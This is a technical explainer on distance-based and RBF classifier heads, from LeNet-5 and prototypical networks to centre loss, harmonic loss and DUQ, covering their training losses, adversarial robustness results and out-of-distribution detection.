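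They tested both signals on a function of one variable, with training inputs between −1 and 1. The optimal network had eight units. The largest score flagged inputs below −1.27 and above 1.09. The density, with its threshold set at the lowest value at any training point, flagged inputs below −1.1 and above 0.99, which is closer to the true range. They also applied the method to a simulated chemical reactor, with 13 measurements as inputs, and to a two-dimensional fault-diagnosis problem. In the fault-diagnosis problem, the boundary of the accepted region followed the data better with 30 units than with fewer.

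In all these cases the centres lay in the same space as the measurements, and the network computed distances there directly, without a learned feature extractor. A reading far from all the training readings therefore couldn't end up near a centre.

### Moving the centres into feature space

When an RBF network works directly on its inputs, the number of centres needed to cover the input space grows exponentially with the number of inputs. At ten positions per input, an interval takes ten centres, a square takes a hundred, and the space of 13 reactor measurements takes 10¹³. Clustering reduces the number by placing centres only where there is data, but images of a single digit still vary in position, slant, thickness and style, and each combination of these may need its own centre. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attribute the poor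 generalisation of RBF units to their lack of invariance, meaning that a unit that responds to one image does not respond to a substantially transformed version of it.

LeNet-5, built by LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Haffner, avoided the problem by applying a convolutional feature extractor first. One centre per class was then enough. Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, describe its output for class k as a penalty, the squared distance

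d_k = ‖φ(x) − μ_k‖²

and the class with the smallest penalty wins. In the first of two training schemes, the centroids were fixed codes. Each was a small bitmap of the character, with every pixel set to +1 or −1, and training minimised the average penalty of the correct class. The last layer of the feature extractor used a scaled tanh, whose output flattens out at ±1.7159. Placing the codes at ±1 kept the targets away from the flat parts, where gradients are close to zero.

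In the other scheme, the network also learned the centroids, starting from the bitmaps. Minimising the correct class's penalty is no longer enough, because the network can reach a perfect loss of zero by moving all the centroids to one point and mapping every image there. LeCun and colleagues added a second term to prevent this. For an image of class y, the loss became

d_y + log( exp(−λ) + Σ_j exp(−d_j) )

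where λ is a positive constant. The logarithm is large when the feature vector is close to many centroids at once. If ten classes collapse to a single point, every distance is zero and the loss is at least log 10, or 2.30. If the features sit on the correct centroid and far from the rest, the loss is only log(1 + exp(−λ)), which is nearly zero for large λ.

The constant also changes what happens far from the data. Habib Zadeh and colleagues showed that this loss is the negative log of the probability

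p_k = exp(−d_k) / ( exp(−λ) + Σ_j exp(−d_j) )

with the remaining probability going to an extra "none of these" class. Without exp(−λ), this would be softmax over squared distances, and so a linear head. With it, every p_k falls to zero far from the centroids. In the one-feature example with centroids at ±1 and λ = 2, the positive class gets a probability of 0.867 at φ = 1 and 0.119 at φ = 3, where the extra class gets 0.881. The linear head was almost certain of the positive class there. The constant also discourages the centroids from drifting away from the data, since the loss rises once a feature vector is much further than λ from every centroid.

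### Why linear heads took over

In 2003, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt used softmax and cross-entropy instead of an RBF output layer and reported slightly better accuracy and faster training. Habib Zadeh and colleagues write that the settings LeNet-5 needed to keep its gradients from vanishing were tuned to MNIST, which made the design hard to reuse on other data. They found that the RBF output layer had since disappeared from the deep learning literature.

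The usual explanation is that gradients vanish far from the centres. For the kernel score exp(−d²/2σ²), the slope with respect to distance has size (d/σ²) exp(−d²/2σ²). With σ = 1, that is 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.00002 at 5, and 2 × 10⁻²¹ at 10. If the loss is the squared error of the score, an example that starts far from its centroid produces almost no gradient, so training can't move it closer. By contrast, when a linear head is trained with softmax and cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit is p_y − 1, which is close to its maximum size when the prediction is most wrong.

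This explanation doesn't apply to every distance-based layer. The slope of a squared distance is 2d, which grows with the distance d. Habib Zadeh and colleagues instead trace LeNet-5's difficulty to its saturating tanh units. ReLU units, which later became standard, don't saturate for positive inputs.

A linear head can also reproduce every decision of LeNet-5's output layer, apart from rejections, because softmax over squared distances is itself a linear head. The switch lost only the distances, which can be used to reject inputs that aren't digits, but a test set consisting entirely of digits doesn't measure that ability.

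### Adversarial tests of a shallow network

Interest in RBF units revived with the discovery of adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to make a classifier fail. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed these failures to the linearity of standard networks. Their fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss. These small shifts add up in a linear unit, so with hundreds of pixels the total effect can be large.

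"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compared an RBF network with no hidden layers to a shallow softmax classifier and a maxout network (a deep network with piecewise linear units). One test used MNIST digits with each pixel altered by up to ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other used 10,000 images of Gaussian noise and counted an error whenever any digit got a probability above 0.5.

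| Classifier | Error on altered digits | Confidence when wrong | Error on noise | Confidence when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shallow softmax | 99.9% | 79.3% | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Maxout with softmax | 89.4% | 97.6% | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Shallow RBF | 55.4% | 1.2% | 0% | none |

The RBF network still misclassified more than half of the altered digits, but with very low confidence. Its confidence on unaltered test images averaged 60.6%. A user could have rejected nearly all of these errors by setting a confidence threshold.

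The noise result is weaker evidence. Each noise pixel has a variance of 1, so the expected squared distance from any centre is at least 784, the number of pixels. No two valid images can be further apart than that. The exponential in an RBF unit is small at such distances, so the test mostly confirms what the formula already implies. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a maxout network to make zero errors on Gaussian noise, although it remained vulnerable to noise altered by a gradient step.

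They failed to carry the advantage over to deep networks. Every deep model they tried that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate on its training set.

### Deep RBF networks with rejection

Habib Zadeh and colleagues got such networks to train by changing the loss and dropping the saturating units. Their distance for class k is

d_k(x) = ‖A_kᵀ φ(x) + b_k‖_p^p

where the learned matrix A_k selects and scales the directions that matter for that class, and p is 1 or 2. With p = 1, the distance is a sum of absolute values. The loss for an example of class y is

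d_y + Σ_{j≠y} max(0, λ − d_j)

which always pulls the example towards its own class and pushes away every other class closer than λ. After training, the network rejects an input if its smallest distance exceeds a threshold T.

On MNIST, with a small convolutional extractor producing ten features, the best version of this loss reached 99.22% accuracy without rejection. The same extractor with a softmax head reached 99.06%, a difference of 16 images in 10,000. Plain squared Euclidean distance with the LeNet-5 loss, the combination closest to the original design, reached only 97.18%, which supports the view that LeNet-5 depended on its special settings.

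For the adversarial tests, they took 100 test images and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong digits. They set T so that accuracy on clean images, with rejections counted as errors, fell to either 98% or 95%. The table gives the average number of wrong digits per image, out of nine, for which each attack succeeded. "Noise" means they added random noise to the training images.

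| Network | One-step sign attack | Iterated sign attack | Gradient attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 1.80 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| Softmax, noise | 2.18 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| Deep RBF, 98% | 0.79 | 3.93 | 0.60 |
| Deep RBF, 98%, noise | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Deep RBF, 95% | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.25 |
| Deep RBF, 95%, noise | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The deep RBF network was much harder to fool when it was trained with noise and used a strict threshold. Without the noise, and at the looser threshold, the iterated attack succeeded almost four times as often against it as against the softmax network, though it had to change the images more (a root mean square change of 0.175 per pixel, compared with 0.050 for the softmax network). The tests also gave the softmax network no option to reject, so they don't separate the benefit of using distances from the benefit of having a threshold.

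A stronger attack, which used the L-BFGS optimisation method, often fooled even the deep RBF networks. For networks trained with noise, it needed an average change of 0.116 per pixel to fool the RBF networks at the 98% threshold, compared with 0.075 for softmax. Habib Zadeh and colleagues observed that the altered images often began to resemble the target digit, which makes the network's answer partly right. But the attack also worked when it started from pure noise, with an average change of 0.089. The RBF networks may therefore have resisted the weaker attacks partly because those attacks failed to find altered images that existed. All the experiments used MNIST and a two-layer extractor, and Habib Zadeh and colleagues called for tests on harder datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

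## How are class prototypes learned together with a deep network?

The obvious prototype for a class is the mean of its feature vectors, but the network's features change with every training step, so the means go out of date almost immediately. Some methods recompute the means from a few examples at each step or keep running averages. Others train the prototypes as ordinary parameters, or fix them in advance and train the network to move the features toward them.

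Most of these methods classify about as accurately as a linear head. Many also add a loss term to pull each class into a tight cluster, and it usually does. There is much less evidence that tight clusters help detect inputs far from the training data.

### Nearest class mean

Once the feature extractor is finished, the class means stay fixed and can serve as centroids without training. The classifier picks the class whose centroid is nearest. Mensink, Verbeek and colleagues (2013) used this rule with hand-designed image features in *Distance-Based Image Classification*. They learned a linear map that brought images closer to their own class mean than to the others. Adding a class then required computing only its mean.

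*Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies the nearest-mean rule to features from frozen, pretrained networks. It also trains a small classifier on the same features, and treats a photograph as familiar if the classifier and the rule agree on the class. This test ignores the size of the distance, so an animal far from all five class means passes if both methods choose the same class.

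### One episode of a prototypical network

Snell and colleagues designed prototypical networks for few-shot classification, in which a classifier has to learn new classes from a handful of examples each. Training consists of many small episodes that imitate this task:

1. Pick a few classes at random. From each, draw some labelled "support" examples and some separate "query" examples.
2. Compute all the feature vectors, and average the support vectors of each class to get its prototype.
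3. For each query, compute class probabilities by applying softmax to the negative squared distances to the prototypes.
4. Average −log p_y over the queries, where y is the correct class, and update the network by gradient descent.

Suppose an episode has two classes, A and B. The support vectors of A are (0, 1) and (2, 1), so its prototype is (1, 1). The support vectors of B are (3, 0) and (5, 2), so its prototype is (4, 1). A query from A at (2, 1) has squared distances of 1 and 4 to the two prototypes, which gives class A a probability of 0.953 and a loss of 0.049. A query from B at (2.5, 1) is equally far from both prototypes, so its loss is 0.693. The episode's loss is the average of the two, 0.371. Because the prototypes are averages of feature vectors, the gradient passes through the support examples as well as the queries.

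The prototypes last for only one episode. *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (2018) points out that all the learned parameters are in the feature extractor. The model computes prototypes for new classes by the same averaging.

Matching networks, an earlier method, compare each query with every support example instead of with one prototype per class. The two methods are equivalent when each class has a single support example. According to *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020), prototypical networks were more accurate on five-class tasks from Omniglot (handwritten characters) and miniImageNet (photographs), with one or five examples per class. Snell and colleagues also tried learning a separate variance for each class and dimension, but found no improvement. They suggested that the feature extractor was flexible enough without it.

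Every query in a standard episode belongs to one of the episode's classes, so training never includes an input that the network should reject.

### Why a classification loss leaves classes spread out

With squared distances, gradient descent on −log p_y moves a feature vector φ of class y in the direction

μ_y − Σ_k p_k μ_k

The position of φ affects this direction only through the probabilities. With two classes, the direction is always parallel to the line between the centroids, so following it never brings a query closer to that line. In the episode above, a query from A at (2, 50) would get the same push as the one at (2, 1), although it is about 49 units from its prototype.

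The push also continues past the centroid, because the probability of the correct class keeps rising beyond it, as in the one-feature example with centroids at +1 and −1. Moving an example away from its own centroid can therefore lower the loss, as long as the example also moves away from the other class.

Training in episodes creates some indirect pressure towards compact classes. If a class is widely spread, a prototype averaged from a few examples varies a lot between episodes, and some queries end up closer to another class's prototype. A head with stable centroids doesn't create this pressure.

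### Centre loss

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, added a direct penalty on spread. They kept the linear head and its cross-entropy loss L_CE, and trained the network on

L = L_CE + (λ/2) ‖φ − μ_y‖²

In the one-feature example, cross-entropy alone has no best position, because moving further out always lowers the loss. Adding the penalty with λ = 1 and the centre held at 1 gives a best position of φ ≈ 1.06, and λ = 0.1 gives about 1.26. With two features, the penalty also pulls back examples that have drifted sideways.

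The centres are running averages. After each batch, the centre of class c moves part of the way towards the N_c examples of that class in the batch:

μ_c ← μ_c − α Σ_{i in c} (μ_c − φ_i) / (1 + N_c)

where α is a rate between 0 and 1. The centres shape the features during training but play no part in the linear head's predictions.

Since the penalty measures absolute distance, a network can reduce it without making the classes more distinct. If all the features shrink by a factor of ten and the head's weights grow by the same factor, the cross-entropy stays the same but the penalty falls by a factor of a hundred. A low centre loss is therefore weak evidence of compactness without a check on the distance between classes. Weight decay and other limits on weight growth make this rescaling harder.

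Face recognition benefits from compact classes because it must compare feature vectors directly, as the people to be recognised are often not in the training set. The benefit is less clear in ordinary classification. Miller-Golub and colleagues used centre loss as a baseline with PVT, a small vision transformer. On a dataset of Marathi sign language, centre loss reached 99.95% accuracy, compared with 99.65% for cross-entropy alone. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy alone reached 39.9%, while centre loss was not among the top eight losses, the lowest of which reached 37.3%. They concluded that more compact classes rarely led to better accuracy.

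A related method averages once per epoch (one full pass through the training data). *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) averages the outputs for all correctly classified points of each class in a laser scan. During the next epoch, an extra loss term pulls the outputs for that class towards the stored average. The first epoch omits this term because there are no averages yet.

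### Convolutional prototype learning

*Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning* (2018), by Yang and colleagues, replaces the linear head with learned prototypes. Each class has several prototypes, so it can occupy separate clusters, such as sevens written with and without a crossbar. Training adjusts the prototypes and the convolutional network together, and the classifier assigns each input to the class of the nearest prototype.

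If m_kj is prototype j of class k, the loss for an example of class y is

−log( Σ_j exp(−γ‖φ − m_yj‖²) / Σ_k Σ_j exp(−γ‖φ − m_kj‖²) ) + λ‖φ − m_y*‖²

where m_y* is the nearest prototype of the correct class, and γ and λ are positive constants. The first term is a classification loss that adds up the probabilities of a class's prototypes. The second resembles centre loss, but its target is one of the prototypes that the head uses to classify. On its own, the second term would allow all the prototypes and features to collapse to one point, as in LeNet-5, and the first term prevents this.

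Yang and colleagues reported that their method matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of convolutional networks with softmax and was better at rejecting unfamiliar images. Rejection has to use the distances themselves, because ‖φ‖² still cancels from the probabilities.

### Fixed centres as far apart as possible

Learned centres can end up close together, which leaves little room between classes. *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (2018), by Pang and colleagues, fixes the centres before training instead. They started from two equally common Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, whose means are a Mahalanobis distance Δ apart. The expected distance from an example to the boundary between the classes is

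√(2/π) exp(−Δ²/8) + (Δ/2)(1 − 2Φ(−Δ/2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This increases with Δ and is close to Δ/2 for well-separated classes. For Δ = 4 it is 2.02. An attacker therefore has to move an average example further when the centres are further apart.

With K centres at distance R from the origin, a short argument gives the best arrangement. The squared distances between all pairs of centres add up to

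K Σ_i ‖μ_i‖² − ‖Σ_i μ_i‖² ≤ K²R²

There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the average squared distance is at most 2KR²/(K − 1), and the squared distance between the closest pair can't exceed that average. A regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four, reaches this limit because all its pairs are equally far apart and its centres sum to zero. For ten classes, the distance between centres is 1.49R, and the arrangement needs at least nine features.

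The 2018 network applied softmax to squared distances from these centres, which makes it a linear head with fixed weights. It therefore had no term to keep classes compact. In 2020, Pang and colleagues dropped the softmax in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* and minimised

½‖φ − μ_y‖²

With this method, the classes can't collapse together because the centres don't move. Accuracy on clean images stayed close to that of softmax. The main claimed benefit was resistance to adversarial examples, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) defeated the method, along with twelve other defences, using tailored attacks.

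### Class anchor clustering

*Class Anchor Clustering* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2020) used fixed centres for open-set recognition, the task of detecting classes that were absent from training. It measured distance in the space of the network's K outputs. The centre, or anchor, for class k has the value α in position k and 0 everywhere else. With their mean subtracted, the anchors form a regular simplex, the same shape as the centres of Pang and colleagues.

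With d_k for the unsquared distance to anchor k, the loss is

log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(d_y − d_j)) + λ d_y

The first term of the loss is the cross-entropy of a softmax over negative distances, and the second pulls each example towards its class anchor. Miller and colleagues reported the best results among distance-based open-set classifiers on all six standard benchmarks. On TinyImageNet (small photographs from 200 classes), AUROC rose by 15.2% without reducing classification accuracy. Fixed anchors worked better than learned centres for detecting unknown classes, especially on photographs of objects and with many training classes.

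These benchmarks mostly use held-out classes of similar images, so they don't test very distant inputs. The outlier score might fail on such inputs. It is the smallest value over the classes of d_k(1 − p_k), where p_k is the softmax probability. With ten classes and α = 10, an output 1,000 units beyond one anchor, directly away from the origin, has a probability so close to 1 that its score is only 0.39. An output halfway between two anchors is about 7 units from each and scores 3.6. The far more distant output is therefore rated as more familiar, whereas the plain distance would rank the two correctly.

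### IsoMax

IsoMax, introduced by Macêdo and colleagues, replaces the linear head but adds no separate penalty for spread. Its prototypes are learned parameters, and its training loss is

−log( exp(−s d_y) / Σ_k exp(−s d_k) )

where d_k is again the unsquared distance and s is the scale, typically 10, that they remove after training by setting it to 1. The outlier score is the entropy of the resulting probabilities, −Σ_k p_k log p_k.

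Unsquared distances favour the centroid slightly. With centroids at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), an example at (1, 0) is 2 units closer to its own centroid than to the other, while an example at (1, 1) is only 1.24 units closer. But multiplying the distances by 10 makes both losses negligible, at about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 4 × 10⁻⁶, so training does little to tighten a class once it is well separated.

Removing the scale s does not change which class wins, but it makes the probabilities much more even. Suppose an input is 1 unit closer to its own class's prototype than to each of nine others. With s = 10, that class gets a probability of 0.9996, and the entropy is 0.0045. With s = 1, the probability is 0.232 and the entropy is 2.23, close to the maximum of 2.30. Macêdo and colleagues describe the scale as related to an inverse temperature. Removing it after training deliberately raises the entropy, so the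 final probabilities are not usable estimates of how often the classifier is right.

Macêdo and colleagues reported much better OOD detection than with an ordinary softmax loss and knew of no drawbacks. They attributed the poor detection of ordinary networks to the loss, not the networks. The successor method, *Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss*, uses the distance to the nearest prototype as its outlier score and improved detection further.

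### Harmonic loss and its finite optimum

The harmonic loss of Baek and colleagues also uses learned prototypes. With its inverse-power probabilities, the loss −log p_y becomes

log Σ_j (d_y/d_j)ⁿ

This reaches zero when the feature vector sits exactly on its own prototype, so the classification loss itself rewards compactness.

A linear head can approach zero loss only as its weights grow without limit. Baek and colleagues state a theorem that the harmonic loss has a minimum at finite weights. Their proof uses the fact that multiplying the features and the prototypes by the same number does not change the loss.

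A direct argument shows that a finite minimum exists when the features are fixed, which that observation alone does not show. If one prototype moves to infinity while others stay, its class gets a probability of zero and the loss becomes infinite. If all the prototypes move to infinity together, the ratios between the distances become the same for every input, so the head gives every input the same output. Neither case gives a lower loss than prototypes that separate the classes.

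A second theorem concerns interpretability: each prototype should be a weighted average of the examples in its class. This is only approximately true. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

μ_k = Σ_i a_i φ_i / Σ_i a_i, with a_i = (1[y_i = k] − p_k(x_i)) / ‖φ_i − μ_k‖²

where 1[y_i = k] is 1 for examples of class k and 0 for all others. Examples of other classes therefore have negative weights, which push the prototype away from them. The proof by Baek and colleagues treats these contributions as negligible, which is reasonable if the classes are well separated.

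The exponent n controls how compact the classes need to be, and a large n removes most of the incentive to form tight clusters. If all the wrong prototypes are equally far from an example, giving the correct class a probability of 0.9 among 100 classes requires the example to be 891 times closer to its own prototype when n = 1, but only 1.5 times closer when n = 16. With n = 28 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a factor of 1.6 is enough for the same probability.

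### Tests of harmonic loss

Baek and colleagues first used five points in a plane, each its own class, with one in the middle of the other four. Their linear layer could not classify the middle point, but the harmonic layer could. However, their linear layer omitted the constants (bias terms) that a linear head normally includes. A linear layer with these constants can compute softmax over squared distances, which classifies all five points correctly, so the example shows no advantage for the harmonic layer over an ordinary linear layer.

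With n = 1, the next tests compared small fully connected networks and transformers on five small tasks, including addition modulo 31 and completing a parallelogram on a 5 × 5 grid. They measured how compact the learned embeddings were by the share of variance along the two directions of greatest variance. On modular addition, this share was 100% in 14 of 20 runs for fully connected networks with harmonic loss, and the embeddings formed a circle. With cross-entropy, it ranged from 35% to 63%. But on a task that sorted numbers into equivalence classes, the range was lower for harmonic loss (64% to 92%) than for cross-entropy (86% to 98%).

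Harmonic loss also reduced grokking, a delay between learning the training data and generalising to new data. On modular addition, the standard network often failed to generalise without weight decay, and with strong weight decay it generalised only after a long delay. The harmonic network generalised quickly without weight decay. Changing one component at a time showed that modular addition needed both the distances and the inverse-power rule for the full effect, while either one was enough on the grid task.

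On MNIST, a single layer trained directly on the pixels reached 92.49% accuracy with harmonic loss and 92.50% with cross-entropy. The harmonic weights looked like images of the digits, with values near zero around the edges.

The language-model test used GPT-2 small, with 128 million parameters, trained for 10,000 steps on web text with n = 28. The final validation loss was 3.146 with harmonic loss and 3.159 with cross-entropy, which gives the harmonic model about 1.3% lower perplexity. The harmonic model also had a peak learning rate ten times as high and a shorter warm-up, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The harmonic model's word embeddings had more regular geometry. In all twelve sets of word pairs tested, the four embeddings from two pairs, such as jump/jumped and fasten/fastened, came closer to forming a parallelogram. This did not clearly make the features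 more useful, since small classifiers trained on them to judge sentiment and grammar scored about the same for both models.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer image classifier) reached 75.08% accuracy with harmonic loss and 74.17% with cross-entropy. The same comparison lists a published cross-entropy result of 77.6%, so the 0.91-point gain from harmonic loss is smaller than the 3.4-point difference between the two cross-entropy implementations. Baek and colleagues expect cross-entropy to remain better for tasks that suit a linear boundary.

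### Replication on other networks

Miller-Golub and colleagues also found that harmonic loss removed the grokking delay on modular addition, and that most other distances they tried did the same. Their results on image classification were mixed:

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Harmonic, Euclidean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 54.0% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 62.8% | 65.0% |
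| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 84.3% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-100, fully connected | 26.2% | 11.9% |
| CIFAR-100, small convolutional | 38.0% | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-100, PVT | 39.9% | 28.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 70.1% | 70.5% |

The large gain for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 is partly due to a weak baseline, since well-tuned networks of this type exceed 93% accuracy. The smaller networks may have failed on CIFAR-100 because of the exponent n, which Miller-Golub and colleagues fixed at 1 throughout. With 100 classes, this value requires extremely tight clusters.

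Cosine distance did best with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, at 73.8% accuracy. But focal loss, a reweighted cross-entropy with an ordinary linear head, reached 73.5%. Across 16 combinations of dataset and network, no alternative distance was significantly more accurate than Euclidean distance.

The language-model results are harder to interpret. The paper defines harmonic loss by inverse powers, but its appendix describes the language heads as softmax over negative distances, which is a different rule. It also reports separate results for Euclidean distance and for Minkowski distance with p = 2, which are the same distance. On one model, the "Minkowski" head had better perplexity and the "Euclidean" head had more stable gradients. These differences must come from the implementation or from chance. On the largest model, with about two billion parameters, all the heads gave similar results, so changing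 the head did no visible harm.

### Compact classes and distant inputs

Neither group tested harmonic loss on OOD detection, and compact classes are weak evidence that it would perform well. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 1 in feature space and an unfamiliar input lies 5 units from its centre. If training shrinks the standard deviation to 0.1 and leaves the unfamiliar input where it is, the input becomes much easier to detect. If the input also moves to 0.5 units from the centre, it is still 5 standard deviations away and just as hard to detect as before. None of the losses above includes unfamiliar inputs, so none of them determines which of these happens.

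Strong compression could even discard information needed to detect unusual images. When Miller-Golub and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on MNIST with Euclidean harmonic loss, it reached 99.3% accuracy, and a single direction accounted for more than 90% of the variance in its features. They count this as a gain in interpretability, but features that vary mainly in one direction leave few ways to tell that an image is unusual.

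## How does deterministic uncertainty quantification work?

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), a radial basis classifier by van Amersfoort and colleagues, gives each class an unnormalised kernel score. One pass through one network therefore yields both a predicted class and an outlier score. Deep ensembles, the main alternative at the time, average the predictions of several separately trained networks and need a pass through each.

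Ordinary classification losses do not control where unfamiliar inputs land in feature space. DUQ tries to influence this by penalising the network when its scores respond too much or too little to small changes in the input. In the original tests, the penalty made a large difference on colour photographs and very little on images of clothing. The penalty is also slow and hard to tune, and van Amersfoort later recommended a simpler method.

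### From features to kernel scores

The feature extractor is a standard network without its last layer. For each class c, DUQ multiplies the feature vector φ(x) by a learned matrix W_c, which gives a list of n numbers, and compares that list with the class's centroid μ_c:

k_c = exp( −‖W_c φ(x) − μ_c‖² / (2nσ²) )

Dividing the squared distance by n, the number of coordinates, gives the average squared difference per coordinate. If r_c is the square root of that average, the score for class c is exp(−r_c²/2σ²). With σ = 0.1, a common setting, the score is 0.011 at r_c = 0.3. The model predicts the class with the highest score, and the input is marked as an outlier if that score is low.

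The matrices let each class weight the features differently. Van Amersfoort's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), which revisits the method, reports that they improved both accuracy and uncertainty estimates in practice. However, with 2,048 features and n = 512, each matrix sends at least 1,536 independent directions of feature space to zero, so changes in φ(x) along those directions cannot alter that class's score.

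### One yes-or-no question per class

Like a one-vs-all head, DUQ treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The loss is the binary cross-entropy summed over all classes. For an example of class y, it is

L = −log k_y − Σ_{c≠y} log(1 − k_c)

Suppose σ = 0.1 and there are three classes. An example lies at r = 0.05 from the centroid of its own class and at r = 0.2 and r = 0.5 from the other two. Its scores for the three classes are 0.882, 0.135 and 0.000004. The total loss is 0.270, with 0.125 from the correct class, 0.145 from the nearer wrong class and almost nothing from the remaining class.

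The logarithm in the first term cancels the exponential, leaving r_y²/2σ², so an example that starts far from its centroid gets a strong pull towards it instead of a vanishing gradient. The other terms push the example away from wrong centroids, strongly when it is close to them and very weakly beyond a few length scales.

With ten classes, softmax must give at least one a probability of 0.1 or more, but ten separate yes-or-no scores can all be close to zero. Khanna, Ling and colleagues (2025) also choose binary losses for this reason in *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, arguing that the usual cross-entropy loss trains a network to assign every input to one of the known classes.

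The loss allows all ten class scores to be low, but training never includes an example where they should be, because every training example belongs to some class. The scores fall with distance because of the kernel. If a logistic function of a linear logit replaced the kernel, scores could still rise far from the data, even with the same binary loss. In the one-feature example, a logit of 2φ would give the positive class a score of 0.998 at φ = 3.

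The highest class score can also be low because the input is ambiguous. If identical inputs carry label A half the time and label B the other half, a score of 0.5 for each class minimises the expected loss. An unfamiliar input that lies 1.18 length scales from one centroid also gets a score of 0.5 for that class. When van Amersfoort trained DUQ on two overlapping Gaussian classes, certainty fell in the overlap, as it should. However, DUQ has no formal way to distinguish ambiguity from unfamiliarity.

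### Updating the centroids

Gradient descent trains the feature extractor and the matrices, but not the centroids. Each centroid is a running average of its class's transformed feature vectors, computed from two running totals. If a batch contains B_c examples of class c, the update is

N_c ← γN_c + (1 − γ)B_c

m_c ← γm_c + (1 − γ) Σ_i W_c φ(x_i)

μ_c = m_c / N_c

The sum runs over the class's examples in the batch, and γ is 0.99 or 0.999. For a two-dimensional case, take γ = 0.99, N_c = 10 and m_c = (10, 20), so the centroid is at (1, 2). A new batch has ten examples of the class, and their transformed vectors average (3, 1) and sum to (30, 10). Then

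- N_c becomes 9.9 + 0.1 = 10
- m_c becomes (9.9 + 0.3, 19.8 + 0.1) = (10.2, 19.9)
- μ_c becomes (1.02, 1.99)

The centroid has moved 1% of the way towards the batch average. With twenty such examples, it would have moved about 2%. With none, both totals would have shrunk by the same factor and the centroid would not have moved. A batch's influence halves after about 69 further updates when γ = 0.99 and after about 690 when γ = 0.999, so the larger value makes the centroid more stable but slower to follow changes in the features.

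The centroids are averages of training data, so they stay close to it, as a distance-based outlier score requires. The class mean minimises only the part of the loss that pulls examples towards their own centroid. Van Amersfoort writes that, for a fixed network, the rule leads to the centroids that minimise the loss, but the terms for the wrong classes would shift the best position slightly. This shift is negligible once the classes are well separated.

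Those terms also keep the centroids moving apart, because the push away from wrong centroids fades with distance but never reaches zero. A penalty on the size of the feature extractor's weights stops this.

### What the gradient penalty does

DUQ adds the following term to the loss:

λ ( ‖∇ₓ Σ_c k_c‖² − 1 )²

The gradient is taken with respect to the input x, so its length measures how fast the total score changes as the pixels change. The penalty is zero when the length is 1 and positive on either side:

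- **Above 1**, it pushes the length down. This makes the scores smooth, so a tiny change to an image cannot swing them, which helps the network generalise.
- **Below 1**, it pushes the length up. This makes the scores sensitive, so the network cannot simply ignore changes in the input.

With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 for a gradient of length 0 and 4.5 for a gradient of length 2. A one-sided version, λ max(0, ‖∇ₓ Σ_c k_c‖² − 1), penalizes only gradients longer than 1. A network that gives every input the same score is perfectly smooth and has a one-sided penalty of 0, so smoothness alone does not prevent feature collapse.

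It would be more natural to apply the penalty to the feature vector, since the collapse happens there, but computing the derivative of every feature with respect to every pixel takes a lot of computation. Van Amersfoort tried estimating the size of these derivatives from random projections, which worked well on a two-dimensional toy problem but was too noisy on larger datasets. Van Amersfoort concedes in the thesis that the sum of the scores is not obviously the best place for the penalty, but defends the choice on experimental grounds.

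The choice has an odd consequence. By the chain rule, the gradient of k_c contains the factor

k_c (W_c φ(x) − μ_c) / (nσ²)

This is zero at the centroid and nearly zero far from it. A training example that sits exactly on its own centroid, far from the other centroids, therefore has a gradient of about zero however sensitive its features are, and making them more sensitive does not reduce the penalty. Moving the example off its centroid does reduce it, but also raises the classification loss. So the penalty controls feature sensitivity only indirectly, and only at inputs where training evaluates it.

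*The Compact Support Neural Network* raises the related objection that a function can change smoothly and still have high confidence far from the training examples, so smoothness may be necessary for good uncertainty but is not sufficient. It also notes that DUQ's inventors described their argument for keeping the gradient away from zero as speculative. Its design uses units that output exactly zero away from the training examples, and it reports better OOD detection and fewer test errors than DUQ.

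Sensitivity may also reduce accuracy. Van Amersfoort gives the example of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each drawn from a standard Gaussian, where only the sign of x₁ determines the label. An ideal classifier ignores x₂, so it treats x₂ = 1,000 as ordinary. A user would want a warning about that value if x₂ were a medical measurement, but not if it were the temperature on a distant planet. The network can't learn from the labels which case applies, and a penalty that forces it to respond to x₂ makes classification harder in both.

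### Choosing the length scale and penalty weight

For the image experiments, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose σ first, with λ set to zero. They tried values of σ up to 1 and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy, which was 0.1 for both datasets. This method doesn't use OOD data, but the most accurate σ may not be the best for detecting outliers. On the toy problem below, accuracy hardly depended on σ, but the uncertainty looked right only for values between 0.05 and 0.5.

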